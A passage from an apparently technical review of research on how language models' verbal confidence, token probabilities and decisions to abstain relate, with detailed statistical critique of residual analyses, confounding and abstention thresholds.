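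A model can also have a high AUROC for the decision and still abstain poorly. With a single prompt, it can withhold mainly its low-rated answers but withhold far too few. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt set a penalty for wrong answers. Models mostly kept answering when the penalty was high, and lost far more than if they had abstained according to their own stated confidence.

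### The neutral prompt

Kumaran repeated the decision stage without the false warning that some questions have no correct answer. The median gap was +0.16 for labels, +0.20 for 0–100 ratings and +0.01 for token probability. The warning therefore can't fully explain the gap in verbal confidence. It may have contributed to the exceptions, because without it GPT-4o's token-probability gap on SimpleQA fell from +0.10 to +0.02 and Gemma 3's from +0.14 to +0.09.

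With this prompt, the labels also predicted decisions better than token probability did (0.77 versus 0.71 on average). Most of that advantage comes from Gemma 4, whose labels reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SimpleQA and 0.97 on MMLU-Pro. But Gemma 4 withheld only 66 answers on SimpleQA and 20 on MMLU-Pro, and rare abstentions tend to be easier to predict.

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3's label gap shrank to +0.04. It withheld about 75% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to correctness. Its labels predicted those decisions only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.64.

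This check is only a partial replication. It uses new decisions but the same questions, answers and ratings, so any peculiarity in the ratings affects both sets of results.

### Reasoning models

For the reasoning models' labels, the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 cells, with a median of +0.16, and in 13 of them the confidence interval excluded zero. The largest gap was +0.27, for Qwen on SuperGPQA-hard. The only negative gap was −0.08, for Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, where it gave nearly all its answers very high ratings.

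A rating can predict correctness fairly well and still have a gap. GPT-oss's labels on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness, higher than any verbal score in the table above. Their gap was still +0.19, because their AUROC for the decision was 0.96.

The contrast with token probability is much weaker in these models. In the seven cells where Kumaran could measure token probability, its median gap was −0.03. But Qwen's scores were all between 0.51 and 0.59, so Qwen's gaps are small because its token probability predicts almost nothing. Token probability was clearly informative about both outcomes only for Gemini on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. In those two cells, Gemini's label gaps were just +0.04 and +0.05, and both intervals included zero. The reasoning results are therefore good evidence that verbal confidence has a gap, but weak evidence that token probability lacks one.

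### All the cells together

The mean gap across all 46 verbal-confidence cells was +0.16. Sixteen of these cells come from the reasoning models. The other 30 cover four non-reasoning models across two datasets, two confidence scales and two decision prompts, excluding Gemma 4's unusable ratings.

The 46 results are far from independent, because the same model often contributes the same ratings twice, once for each decision prompt. A significance test that treats the results as unrelated therefore exaggerates the certainty. Averaging the published gaps within each model configuration is more cautious. The mean is positive for all eight configurations, ranging from about +0.09 for Gemini 3 Flash to +0.26 for Gemma 4.

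Kumaran also looked at whether a signal that predicts correctness well in a cell predicts the decision well there too. For token probability, the two scores correlated at 0.78 across 23 cells and were close to equal. For verbal confidence, the correlation was 0.51, and the decision score was generally higher than the correctness score by a similar amount whether the correctness score was low or high. This is the best evidence that the two signals behave differently, since it doesn't depend on one or two cells. For token probability in non-reasoning models alone, an increase of 0.10 in the correctness score went with an increase of 0.09 in the decision score, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16.

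### Dividing up the variance

The first of two further analyses measures what each signal adds to the others. Kumaran fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an outcome, using every combination of the labels, the 0–100 ratings and token probability. A signal's *unique* contribution is how much worse the predictions get without it. The rest of the predictive power is *shared*, meaning that more than one signal could supply it.

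In the non-reasoning models, token probability alone accounted for 42–87% of what the three signals together explained about correctness. The verbal measures typically added about 2%. For abstention, the stronger of the two verbal measures uniquely accounted for a median of 34% and token probability for 11%, while 45% was shared.

GPT-4o on SimpleQA is again an exception. Token probability made the largest unique contribution to predicting its abstentions, at 21%, compared with 16% for the 0–100 ratings and 7% for the labels.

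These percentages are shares of what the signals explain, which can be very little. For correctness in Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, the three signals together improved the fit by only 3.5% over predicting the average every time. Kumaran interprets the shared part as structure common to verbal confidence and token probability, but it includes whatever the labels share only with the 0–100 ratings.

The second analysis starts from the confidence values and examines how they vary with the decision and with correctness. It sorts trials into four groups: correct and committed, correct and withheld, wrong and committed, and wrong and withheld. If committed answers had an average rating of 0.85 and withheld ones 0.65, whether right or wrong, the group averages would depend only on the decision. If correct answers averaged 0.85 and wrong ones 0.65, whether committed or withheld, the averages would depend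 only on correctness.

The comparison uses *partial eta squared*, the share of variation associated with one factor after excluding variation associated with the other factor and with the combination of the two. For the labels in non-reasoning models, it was between 0.11 and 0.48 for the decision and never above 0.05 for correctness. For token probability in Qwen on SimpleQA, it was 0.02 for the decision and 0.14 for correctness, but in GPT-4o it was 0.27 and 0.13. GPT-4o's token probability was more closely tied to its decisions than either of its verbal ratings was.

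Verbal confidence also varied more with the decision than with correctness in 13 of the 16 reasoning cells, based on the paper's table. The paper gives the count as 14 in one place and 13 in others.

Unlike AUROC, partial eta squared depends on how common each outcome is, because a rare outcome can account for less of the variation. This usually biases the comparison against Kumaran's conclusion when abstentions are much rarer than errors. Gemma 4 withheld only 15% of its SimpleQA answers, yet its labels scored 0.48 for the decision and 0.01 for correctness. But both analyses use the same trials and ratings as the gap, so they don't independently confirm it.

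### Shared context

One weakness in the comparison between verbal confidence and token probability is that the model sees its earlier answer when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to abstain, but not when the experimenter measures the token probability. Ratings and decisions may therefore agree partly because they are responses to the same text.

Context can have a large effect on token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small models on four datasets. They kept each model's answer and verbal rating fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. After a bare question, token probability predicted correctness with a mean AUROC of 0.57, well below the verbal ratings' 0.70. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer and rating, its mean AUROC rose to 0.76. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset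 pairs, changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal predicted correctness better.

However, these were mostly free-text answers. When the models chose from lettered options, changing the prompt moved the comparison by only 0.04 on average and never reversed it. Kumaran's non-reasoning models also chose from listed options, so the prompt's wording probably matters less for them. But Kim and Kang did not test displaying the earlier answer before measuring the token probability, which is the change that matters most here.

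The other half of their study suggests that rating a displayed answer is a poor way to detect errors. They put an answer into the model's reply and had the model supply only the probability. The model rated correct answers only 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong answers from another model, and in 68% of pairs it rated the correct answer no higher. Shared context could therefore widen the gap both by bringing ratings closer to decisions and by making them worse at predicting correctness.

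The June results limit how much of the gap shared text could explain. If shared text gave verbal confidence a big advantage in predicting decisions, the labels should clearly outperform token probability, but with the cautionary prompt the labels averaged 0.74 and token probability averaged 0.73. Shared text could still be helping the labels, whose coarse ten-step scale might otherwise predict decisions less well. It also remains a serious possible explanation for the large advantage of Gemma 4's labels.

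The March study provides a partial control, because its decision stage never displayed the earlier answer. Verbal confidence still helped to predict abstention in all four models after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probability, so the link doesn't depend on both prompts displaying the answer. But this design is biased toward token probability, because the token probability and the decision both come from the question without an answer, while the rating comes from a prompt that includes one. Token probability also independently helped to predict abstention in all four models, and the similar context may have strengthened that link.

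Evidence from conversations suggests that two confidence measures can disagree even when both are applied to the same answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several measures in a small Qwen model as a user responded to its answers. One was P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" rather than "false" when it judges its own answer. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved. P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. Tran did not test which of the two better predicted decisions to commit, so the study can't settle the objection.

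### A control for shared context

A direct test would add two token-based measures to the existing design, both taken with the earlier answer visible:

| Measure | Earlier answer visible? | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the chosen option, as now | No | Answering |
| Token probability of the same option when the question is repeated | Yes | Answering |
| Probability of "True" for the displayed answer | Yes | Judging the answer |
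| Verbal confidence, as now | Yes | Judging the answer in words or numbers |

The experimenter would calculate the decision-truth gap for all four on the same trials. If the gap became large as soon as the answer was visible, the likely cause would be shared text. If it became large only when the model judged its answer, the cause would more likely be self-evaluation, in whatever form. If only verbal confidence had a large gap, something about stating confidence would be the cause.

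Both new measures are easy to collect from models that reveal their token probabilities. For the "True" measure, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of common variants of the word, such as capitalised forms and those with a leading space. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* reports that a visible answer strengthens a model's belief that the answer is correct, so repeating the question may give probabilities that are all too close to 100% to be useful.

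Reasoning models need a further control because their rating and decision prompts also include the reasoning steps that led to the answer. If those steps contain a remark such as "I'm not certain about this", the model could base both its rating and its decision on that remark. The experimenter could leave the steps out of one prompt, then out of both, and check whether the ratings still predicted the decisions equally well.

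## Separating a decision signal from the effect of a threshold

A model's confidence can predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread, and averages one standard deviation higher for right answers. The AUROC for correctness is then 0.76. If the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, every answer it commits to has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for the decision is 1.0. The decision-truth gap is +0.24, although the model has no special decision signal.

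The gap arises because confidence completely determines the decision to abstain but only partly predicts whether the answer is correct. The gap shrinks if the model follows its confidence less strictly. A model that ignored its confidence and abstained at random would have a decision AUROC of 0.5 and a gap of −0.26.

Kumaran acknowledges that a threshold alone could produce the gaps in the June study. To test whether verbal confidence contains a separate decision signal, he compares two accounts of where the rating comes from.

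### The two accounts

Both accounts start from a truth signal, $z_T$, which is the model's internal evidence that its answer is correct. In both, the model abstains when its verbal confidence, $V$, falls below a threshold. They differ in what else goes into the rating:

$$\text{noisy estimate:}\quad V = z_T + \text{noise}$$

$$\text{decision component:}\quad V = z_T + z_D$$

Here $z_D$ is an inclination to commit or abstain that has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

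Kumaran addresses this by removing $z_T$ from the rating and examining the rest. $z_T$ can't be observed directly, so he uses calibrated token probability in its place because it was the best predictor of correctness in the non-reasoning models. For each cell, he fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the actual rating. If the line predicts 0.70 for an answer that the model rated 0.85, the residual is +0.15.

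Kumaran argues that if the rating is a noisy estimate, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the rating has a decision component, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

### What remained after the subtraction

These are the results for the ten-label ratings with the cautionary prompt:

| Dataset and model | Variance in labels explained by token probability | Residual AUROC, abstention | Residual AUROC, correctness |
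|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 14% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 2% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 11% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 11% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 12% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 8% | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The median is 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, as Kumaran expects from a decision component. The residual predicts abstention better than correctness in all eight cells, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero for both Gemma models on MMLU-Pro.

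The subtraction leaves most of the rating intact, because token probability explains at most 16% of the variance in the labels. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier study that Kumaran co-wrote, found even less overlap. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in verbal confidence when both came from the same run, and 8.4% when they came from different runs.

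GPT-4o's labels on SimpleQA are the weakest case. The subtraction lowers their AUROC for abstention from 0.71 to 0.54, removing 83% of their predictive power above chance. GPT-4o's 0–100 ratings of the same answers have a residual AUROC of 0.68. Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern, with residual AUROCs of 0.77 for its labels and 0.51 for its 0–100 ratings. If there is a decision component, the scale that detects it can differ between models.

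Kumaran also reversed the analysis by subtracting from token probability whatever the labels could predict. The residual had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The verbal-confidence residual predicted abstention about equally well (0.64), and Kumaran found no reliable difference between the two. Only the token-probability residual also predicted correctness. This fits the raw results, where verbal confidence stood out mainly for predicting correctness poorly.

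For the reasoning models, Kumaran subtracted the part of the labels that correctness and token probability together predict. The remainder kept a median of 87% of the labels' power to predict abstention. Subtracting token probability is a weak test in most of those cells, though, because it is nearly uninformative there. In the two cells where it was clearly informative, both from Gemini, the remainder kept 36% of the labels' predictive power on SimpleQA and 78% on MMLU-Pro.

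### Why the residual can point the wrong way

In several cells, the residual's AUROC for correctness is below 0.5, so right answers tend to have lower residuals than wrong ones. Kumaran considers this reversal important evidence, because leftover information about correctness should push the AUROC above 0.5. But the subtraction alone can create a reversal.

Suppose verbal confidence has a correlation of 0.05 with correctness, token probability has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. If all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between the residual and correctness is

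$$0.05 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = -0.04$$

The subtraction removes 0.09 of association with correctness from a rating that had only 0.05. This can happen when the two signals share something unrelated to correctness, such as a preference for familiar names. The straight-line fit doesn't distinguish that overlap from evidence of correctness, so the subtraction takes away evidence that wasn't in the rating.

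Tied ratings make the problem worse. Suppose a model rates two answers "Highly likely", one correct with a token probability of 90% and one wrong with a token probability of 40%. The line predicts a higher rating for the correct answer, so more is subtracted from its rating and it ends up with the lower residual. Even a tiny subtraction breaks every tie in the reverse order of token probability.

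Gemma 4's 0–100 ratings on MMLU-Pro, which were nearly all 100, show how large the effect can be. Their residual had an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness and 0.18 for abstention. Token probability had AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.82 in that cell, so the residual essentially ranked answers in the reverse order of token probability.

Ties probably affect the labels too. For Qwen on SimpleQA, token probability explains only 2% of the variance in the labels, but subtracting the part it explains lowers the AUROC for correctness from 0.56 to 0.42. Such a small adjustment can rarely change the order of answers with different labels, so it must mostly be reordering answers that share a label. The reversals are therefore poor evidence against the noisy-estimate account.

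The same reordering lowers the AUROC for abstention, because committed answers also tend to have higher token probabilities, so the median of 0.64 is probably an underestimate. GPT-4o's 0.54 may be especially affected, since its token probability predicts abstention so well.

An experimenter could avoid the problem by comparing only answers with similar token probabilities and leaving the ratings in their original order. A finer rating would also help. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a way to get one when a model states its confidence as a two-digit number. The experimenter averages over all possible digits, weighting each by its probability, rather than recording only the digits the model outputs. In Qwen3-32B, these digit probabilities carried useful information about confidence beyond the token probability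 of the answer. Some of the weakness of verbal confidence may therefore come from limiting it to a few values.

Kumaran's regressions don't depend on breaking ties, and the verbal measures added very little information about correctness in them. The regressions therefore support the conclusion that verbal confidence adds little beyond token probability, even though the reversals do not.

### Noise can predict the decision too

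A more basic problem is that the noisy-estimate account, as Kumaran words it, does not predict that the residual will be unrelated to abstention. In that account, the model compares $V$, which includes the noise, with the threshold. Positive noise raises the rating and makes the model more likely to commit. The noise therefore predicts the decision, although it contains no information about correctness and reflects no inclination to commit.

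The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the evidence and the noise both follow normal distributions and the model withholds half its answers. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise and the rating. The noise alone then predicts the decision with

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If noise makes up half the variance of the rating, $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the AUROC is

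$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.83$$

This is well above the 0.64 that Kumaran observed, with no decision component at all.

Kumaran makes the same argument about $z_D$, explaining that it predicts the decision because the trials it pushes above the threshold become commitments and those it pulls below become abstentions. That reasoning applies equally to noise. As worded, the two accounts are the same equation with different names for the last term. In both, that term is unrelated to correctness and helps determine the decision.

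A slightly different noisy-estimate account does make Kumaran's prediction. In this version, the model compares $z_T$ itself with the threshold, and noise enters only when the model puts its confidence into words. The noise then doesn't affect the decision, so a residual containing only that noise wouldn't predict abstention. This version is also more realistic, because the decision prompt doesn't include the rating. But the residual did predict abstention, which is evidence against this version.

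The raw data rule out both accounts in their literal form. If a model committed to every answer it rated above some fixed value and withheld the rest, its ratings would predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1.0. The labels' actual AUROCs for abstention were between about 0.65 and 0.82.

A more plausible model adds three things to the truth signal: a factor that affects both the rating and the decision, noise that affects only the rating, and noise that affects only the decision. Kumaran's test detects the shared factor. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the residual and whatever the language model compares with its threshold, so the two would share about a tenth of their variance.

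### Readiness to commit or a shared mistake

The factor shared by the rating and the decision could be readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or an error in the model's estimate of correctness that affects both.

The model that answers "Kazuo Tanaka" to the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award might overestimate the chance that Tanaka won because it has seen his name in many texts about similar prizes. It would then rate the answer highly and commit to it. Over many such questions, these overestimates would make ratings predict decisions without making them any better at predicting correctness, even though each rating would be the model's actual estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

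Fetsch and colleagues used a weak electrical current to produce this kind of error in monkeys. The current acted as false evidence, which changed how often the monkeys took the sure reward, so it would be odd to describe its effect as a change in readiness to commit.

Kumaran's additional controls can't separate the two possibilities. He subtracted whatever the answer's correctness could predict. For SimpleQA, he did the same with a measure of difficulty, the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. Gemma 3's labels kept about 80% of their power to predict abstention, and GPT-4o's kept 17%. But a model's mistaken belief about a particular answer differs from the answer's correctness and the question's difficulty, so these controls leave most of it in place.

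Changing the penalty for errors might help show whether the ratings include readiness to commit. The penalty doesn't affect the chance that Tanaka won the award, but it should affect readiness to commit. An experimenter could ask for ratings under two prompts, one mentioning a severe penalty and the other a trivial one. Lower ratings under the severe penalty would suggest that the ratings include readiness. They could also mean that the model uses more cautious language when the stakes are high, so the experimenter should check whether the changes in ratings match changes in decisions question by question.

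### When the stand-in for truth is noisy

The argument so far relies on token probability being a good substitute for $z_T$. If token probability measures the model's evidence imperfectly, some of that evidence stays in the residual.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simulation of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation in the example is 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the relationship. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, the analysis wrongly found a separate link between ice cream and drowning 92% of the time. Collecting more data makes such false findings more likely, because even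 a spurious link becomes statistically significant.

In Kumaran's analysis, token probability has the same role as the heat ratings. Suppose that half the variance of both the confidence rating and token probability is noise, and the other half is the model's real evidence. Suppose also that the two measures share no error, that neither has a decision component, and that the model commits whenever the evidence is above its median. If the evidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76, the part of the confidence rating that token probability doesn't explain would still predict abstention with an AUROC of about 0.69.

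In this example, though, the residual also predicts correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Leftover evidence should help predict both outcomes, but Kumaran's median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. This is a good reply to the objection, although ties lower the 0.49 by an unknown amount.

The reverse analysis supports the same reply. *Dangers of residual confounding* recommends swapping predictors and outcomes to see whether the results still fit the original interpretation. Kumaran's version swaps the two confidence signals. If they were equally noisy measures of the same evidence, both residuals should predict correctness, but only the one from token probability does so reliably. Imperfect measurement could therefore contribute to the link between the residual and abstention, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

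Subtracting a straight-line fit can also leave some evidence behind, since verbal confidence need not rise in a straight line with token probability. The scale of token probability matters a good deal in these models. Kumaran and colleagues found in their March study that GPT-4o's token probability explained 15.3% of the variation in abstention after temperature scaling but only 6.3% before it. Repeating the subtraction with a flexible curve would be an easy check.

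### Testing token probability against the animal signatures

If token probability predicts correctness well, that only indirectly supports the claim that it measures the model's evidence. In July 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues published a more direct test in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They checked whether the scores that models assign to their answers show the signatures of confidence that researchers had looked for in rats and people.

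Each question had two possible answers. The researchers recorded the *logit difference*, which is the model's pre-softmax score for one answer minus its score for the other. Its sign shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly. With two options, the calibrated token probability of the chosen answer depends on nothing else:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|LD|/T}}$$

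Three of the tasks were visual. The model had to pick the noise patch with the higher contrast, pick the larger of two circles, or decide whether a shape was more angular or more round. The researchers controlled the difficulty by making the difference larger or smaller.

A rat perceives the same odour mixture slightly differently each time, and the signatures depend on this variation. Because a model computes the same scores whenever it receives the same image, the researchers generated many images at each level of difficulty and varied details that didn't affect the answer, such as the random pattern of the noise or the exact position of a circle. Similarly, in the moving-dot task, the experimenter keeps the strength of the motion constant but draws new dots.

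They tested four predictions:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The logit difference moves in the same direction as the evidence.
3. Among equally difficult images, a larger logit difference goes with higher accuracy.
4. As the task gets easier, the logit difference grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors.

The last pattern is the one that Lak and colleagues found in rats' waiting times. Researchers call it the *folded X*.

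Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that can process images, met all four predictions on all three tasks. In the contrast task, the size of its logit difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the difference in contrast. The logit difference therefore reflected something about each image besides the difference in contrast.

Gemma 3 12B met the predictions too, except that its logit difference stayed flat on errors in the contrast task instead of shrinking. Gemma 4 12B met them for contrast and shape, but the researchers excluded its results for circle size because it was right only 51% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the one reasoning model, attempted only the contrast task, where it also had the folded X. The researchers measured its logit difference after cutting off its reasoning at 90% of its length.

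### From images to stored knowledge

Judging contrast is very different from recalling a fact, such as who won an award. A fourth task is closer to SimpleQA because the model had to say which of two cities has the larger population. The ratio of the populations measured the difficulty.

Qwen got only 62% of 50,000 comparisons right. Even so, among pairs with similar ratios, its accuracy was higher when the logit difference was larger, and its results showed the folded X pattern. The pattern was more pronounced in Gemma 3.

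In this task, Qwen's logit difference predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues still interpret it as a readout of the model's evidence, and attribute the low score to noise in what the model recalls. That interpretation is reasonable, but it weakens one reason for doubting verbal confidence. In the June study, the non-reasoning models' ten-label ratings also predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.59. If an accurate readout of poor evidence can score that low, a similar score doesn't show that verbal confidence measures something other than the model's estimate of correctness.

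The folded X did not appear in a harder visual task. The researchers blurred images of coloured objects to different degrees and asked Qwen and Gemini questions about them, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. Among equally blurred images, the logit difference still helped to predict whether an answer was correct. But as the images got clearer, the logit difference on errors grew when Qwen compared numbers of objects and stayed flat in the other cases.

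The researchers do not count the missing pattern against the theory, because blurring removes information without favouring either answer, so they have no exact model of what confidence should look like in this task. But if that is right, finding the pattern would hardly have supported the theory either. SimpleQA has the same limitation, because its questions don't come with a measure of how strongly the evidence favours each option.

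Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, suggest a more specific explanation. They point out that the folded X is predicted on the assumption that the observer can't tell how difficult each trial is. A driver looking at a traffic light through heavy rain can see the rain as well as the light, and should be less sure of the colour because of it. In their simulations, an ideal observer with good information about difficulty became more confident on easier trials whether it was right or wrong. A model that can detect blur should do the same, which would account for Qwen's larger logit differences on errors in clearer images.

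### What the signatures leave open

The folded X also occurs in systems that compute confidence in different ways. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, a study of human confidence ratings, compared seven rules for turning a neural network's output into confidence, including the probability of the chosen answer, the difference between the top two scores, and entropy. All seven rules produced the folded X.

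This matters for the June study because its questions had four or ten options. The probability of the chosen answer and its lead over its rival always rank answers in the same order when there are two options, but they can rank them differently when there are more. The July tests don't show which is the better measure of evidence.

The folded X is also ambiguous because two kinds of model produce it, as Fleming and Daw show in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. In a *first-order* model, the same internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In a *second-order* model, the system evaluates its choice using a partly separate signal. Kumaran suggests that token probability resembles first-order confidence and verbal confidence resembles second-order confidence, but the signatures can't confirm this.

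They also can't show whether the logit difference takes the reliability of the evidence into account. Suppose an observer perceives a stimulus one unit from the boundary. If its perceptual noise has a standard deviation of 1, it has an 84% chance of answering correctly. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is 69%. A signal that represents the probability of being correct should be lower in the noisier case, whereas one that represents only the perceived distance would be the same in both. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* explains that testing for this requires varying the reliability of the stimulus as well as its value. The July study varied reliability and value together, and it acknowledges that its results can't show which kind of signal it found.

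If the logit difference is only the perceived distance, the same token probability could mean different things on different questions. Subtracting it from verbal confidence would remove too much evidence on some questions and too little on others.

### Abstention in the contrast task

The July study also contains a small answer-then-abstain experiment. Qwen saw its earlier answer to a contrast question and had to output it or abstain. In the prompt, the researchers told it to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct, and warned that abstaining would disappoint the user. They settled on 60% by trial and error, because the model almost always output the answer with more permissive prompts and almost always abstained with stricter ones.

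The model withheld 88% of its answers. It was right on 99.95% of those it committed to, compared with 92.2% overall. The researchers call this near-optimal. That is a fair description of which answers the model committed to, but a poor one of how many, because 91% of the answers it withheld were correct. A model that followed the instruction should have committed to most of them.

The size of the logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84. A rule that withheld the same share of answers as the model (88%), choosing those with the smallest logit differences, would have matched the model's decision on 91.6% of trials. Withholding 88% at random would have matched it on 78%, so much of the agreement is due to the high abstention rate.

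The AUROC of 0.84 for abstention is lower than the 0.91 for correctness in the main contrast test. The two figures may come from different sets of trials, but the difference fits the June finding that token probability generally has little or no decision-truth gap. The July study did not measure verbal confidence, so it can't show whether a verbal rating would have predicted these decisions better.

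*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* provides some evidence on whether verbal confidence has the folded X. It compared people's and GPT-4's ratings on 60 questions with two options, four options or none. Confidence in right and wrong answers separated less clearly in GPT-4 than in people, and the pattern varied with the question format. But people's ratings also departed from the folded X, because their confidence in wrong answers rose on the easiest questions. The study measured difficulty by the share of correct responses, a cruder measure than a controlled difference in contrast.

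The city task offers a way to separate readiness to commit from shared mistakes. The 50,000 pairs came from 5,000 cities, so each city appeared in about 20 pairs. For any given pair, an experimenter could use the model's choices in the other pairs to estimate how large it believes each city is. Some of these beliefs will be wrong, and the model should be confidently wrong about pairs that include those cities.

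The experimenter could then collect a verbal confidence rating and a decision to answer or abstain for each pair, and compare pairs where the model believes the populations differ by the same amount. If verbal confidence no longer predicted abstention among those pairs, mistaken beliefs about the cities would explain the link. If it still did, that would be much stronger evidence for a separate readiness signal than subtracting token probability can provide.

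## Estimating the abstention threshold and trying to move it

A model's *abstention threshold* is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Two models could rank their answers identically by confidence, yet one could withhold a tenth of them and the other three quarters because their thresholds differ. A confidence signal can therefore predict which answers a model will withhold without showing how many. An experimenter can estimate the threshold from a model's choices, then test whether instructions or penalties move it.

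### How much GPT-4o gained by abstaining

In their March study, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions with no way to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and an instruction to be cautious that specified no threshold. It answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right.

That is a small gain for giving up more than half the questions. If the model's answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of the ones it withheld were correct. It withheld roughly 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones. (The assumption is only approximately true: the model's original choice was still its favourite of the four answers on 82% of the questions.)

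Software that used the model's token probabilities to decide when to abstain could have done much better. According to the paper's supplement, these probabilities predicted correctness on these questions with an AUROC of 0.746. If confidence is normally distributed, keeping the most confident 43.4% of answers would have given an accuracy of about 82%. The 0.746 also matches the June study's figure for GPT-4o, which suggests that the much higher 0.90 in the March paper's main text is the less reliable figure.

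### Recovering a threshold from choices

The standard method is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the yes-or-no decisions:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - T)/\tau}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's confidence from the run without an abstention option, and $T$ is the threshold. The *policy temperature*, $\tau$, measures how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering. Regression software reports an intercept $\beta_0$ and a slope $\beta_C$, which give $T = -\beta_0/\beta_C$ and $\tau = 1/|\beta_C|$.

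For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues report a threshold of about 77% and a slope of −4.87, which makes the policy temperature about 20 percentage points. At 87% confidence, the model is 10 points above its threshold, so the chance that it abstains is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{4.87 \times 0.10}} \approx 38\%$$

At 97% confidence it still abstains about 27% of the time. With a sharp threshold, it would never abstain at either level.

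The 77% threshold is uncertain because the published regressions imply different thresholds. The slope of −4.87 comes from a regression on confidence alone, and the intercept published with it implies a threshold of 56%. The 77% matches a larger regression that includes several other predictors, when those predictors are held at their averages. Adding predictors this way should not move the threshold by 20 points, so at least one of the published fits is probably wrong.

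A rough check gives a threshold near 70%. GPT-4o's calibration error on these questions was 0.037, so its average confidence must have been within 4 points of its 63.7% accuracy. It abstained slightly more than half the time, so its threshold should be a little above its average confidence, between 66% and 74%.

Noise in the confidence measure also distorts both the fitted threshold and the policy temperature. Suppose a model has a sharp cut-off at 70%, its average confidence is 65%, and half the variation in the experimenter's measure of confidence is noise. The fitted curve will look gradual, because some answers the model was sure of will appear doubtful and vice versa. The fitted threshold will be about 75%, because the noise doubles its apparent distance from the average. A high policy temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself decides gradually or randomly.

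The other models in the March study had these results:

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Threshold | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 77% | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 38% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 18 points |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 68% | 22 points |

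The paper's text reports accuracy on answered questions of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, but its counts of right and wrong answers give the lower figures above. Llama 3.1 70B is missing because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

DeepSeek has a slightly lower threshold than GPT-4o but answers far fewer questions, which implies that fewer of its answers have high confidence after rescaling. Predicting how often a model abstains therefore requires knowing both its threshold and how its confidence is distributed.

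### Rival explanations for the choices

GPT-4o could have been avoiding questions of a certain kind without using its confidence at all. Kumaran and colleagues tested three alternatives:

- Difficulty was the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled each time, that got the question right.
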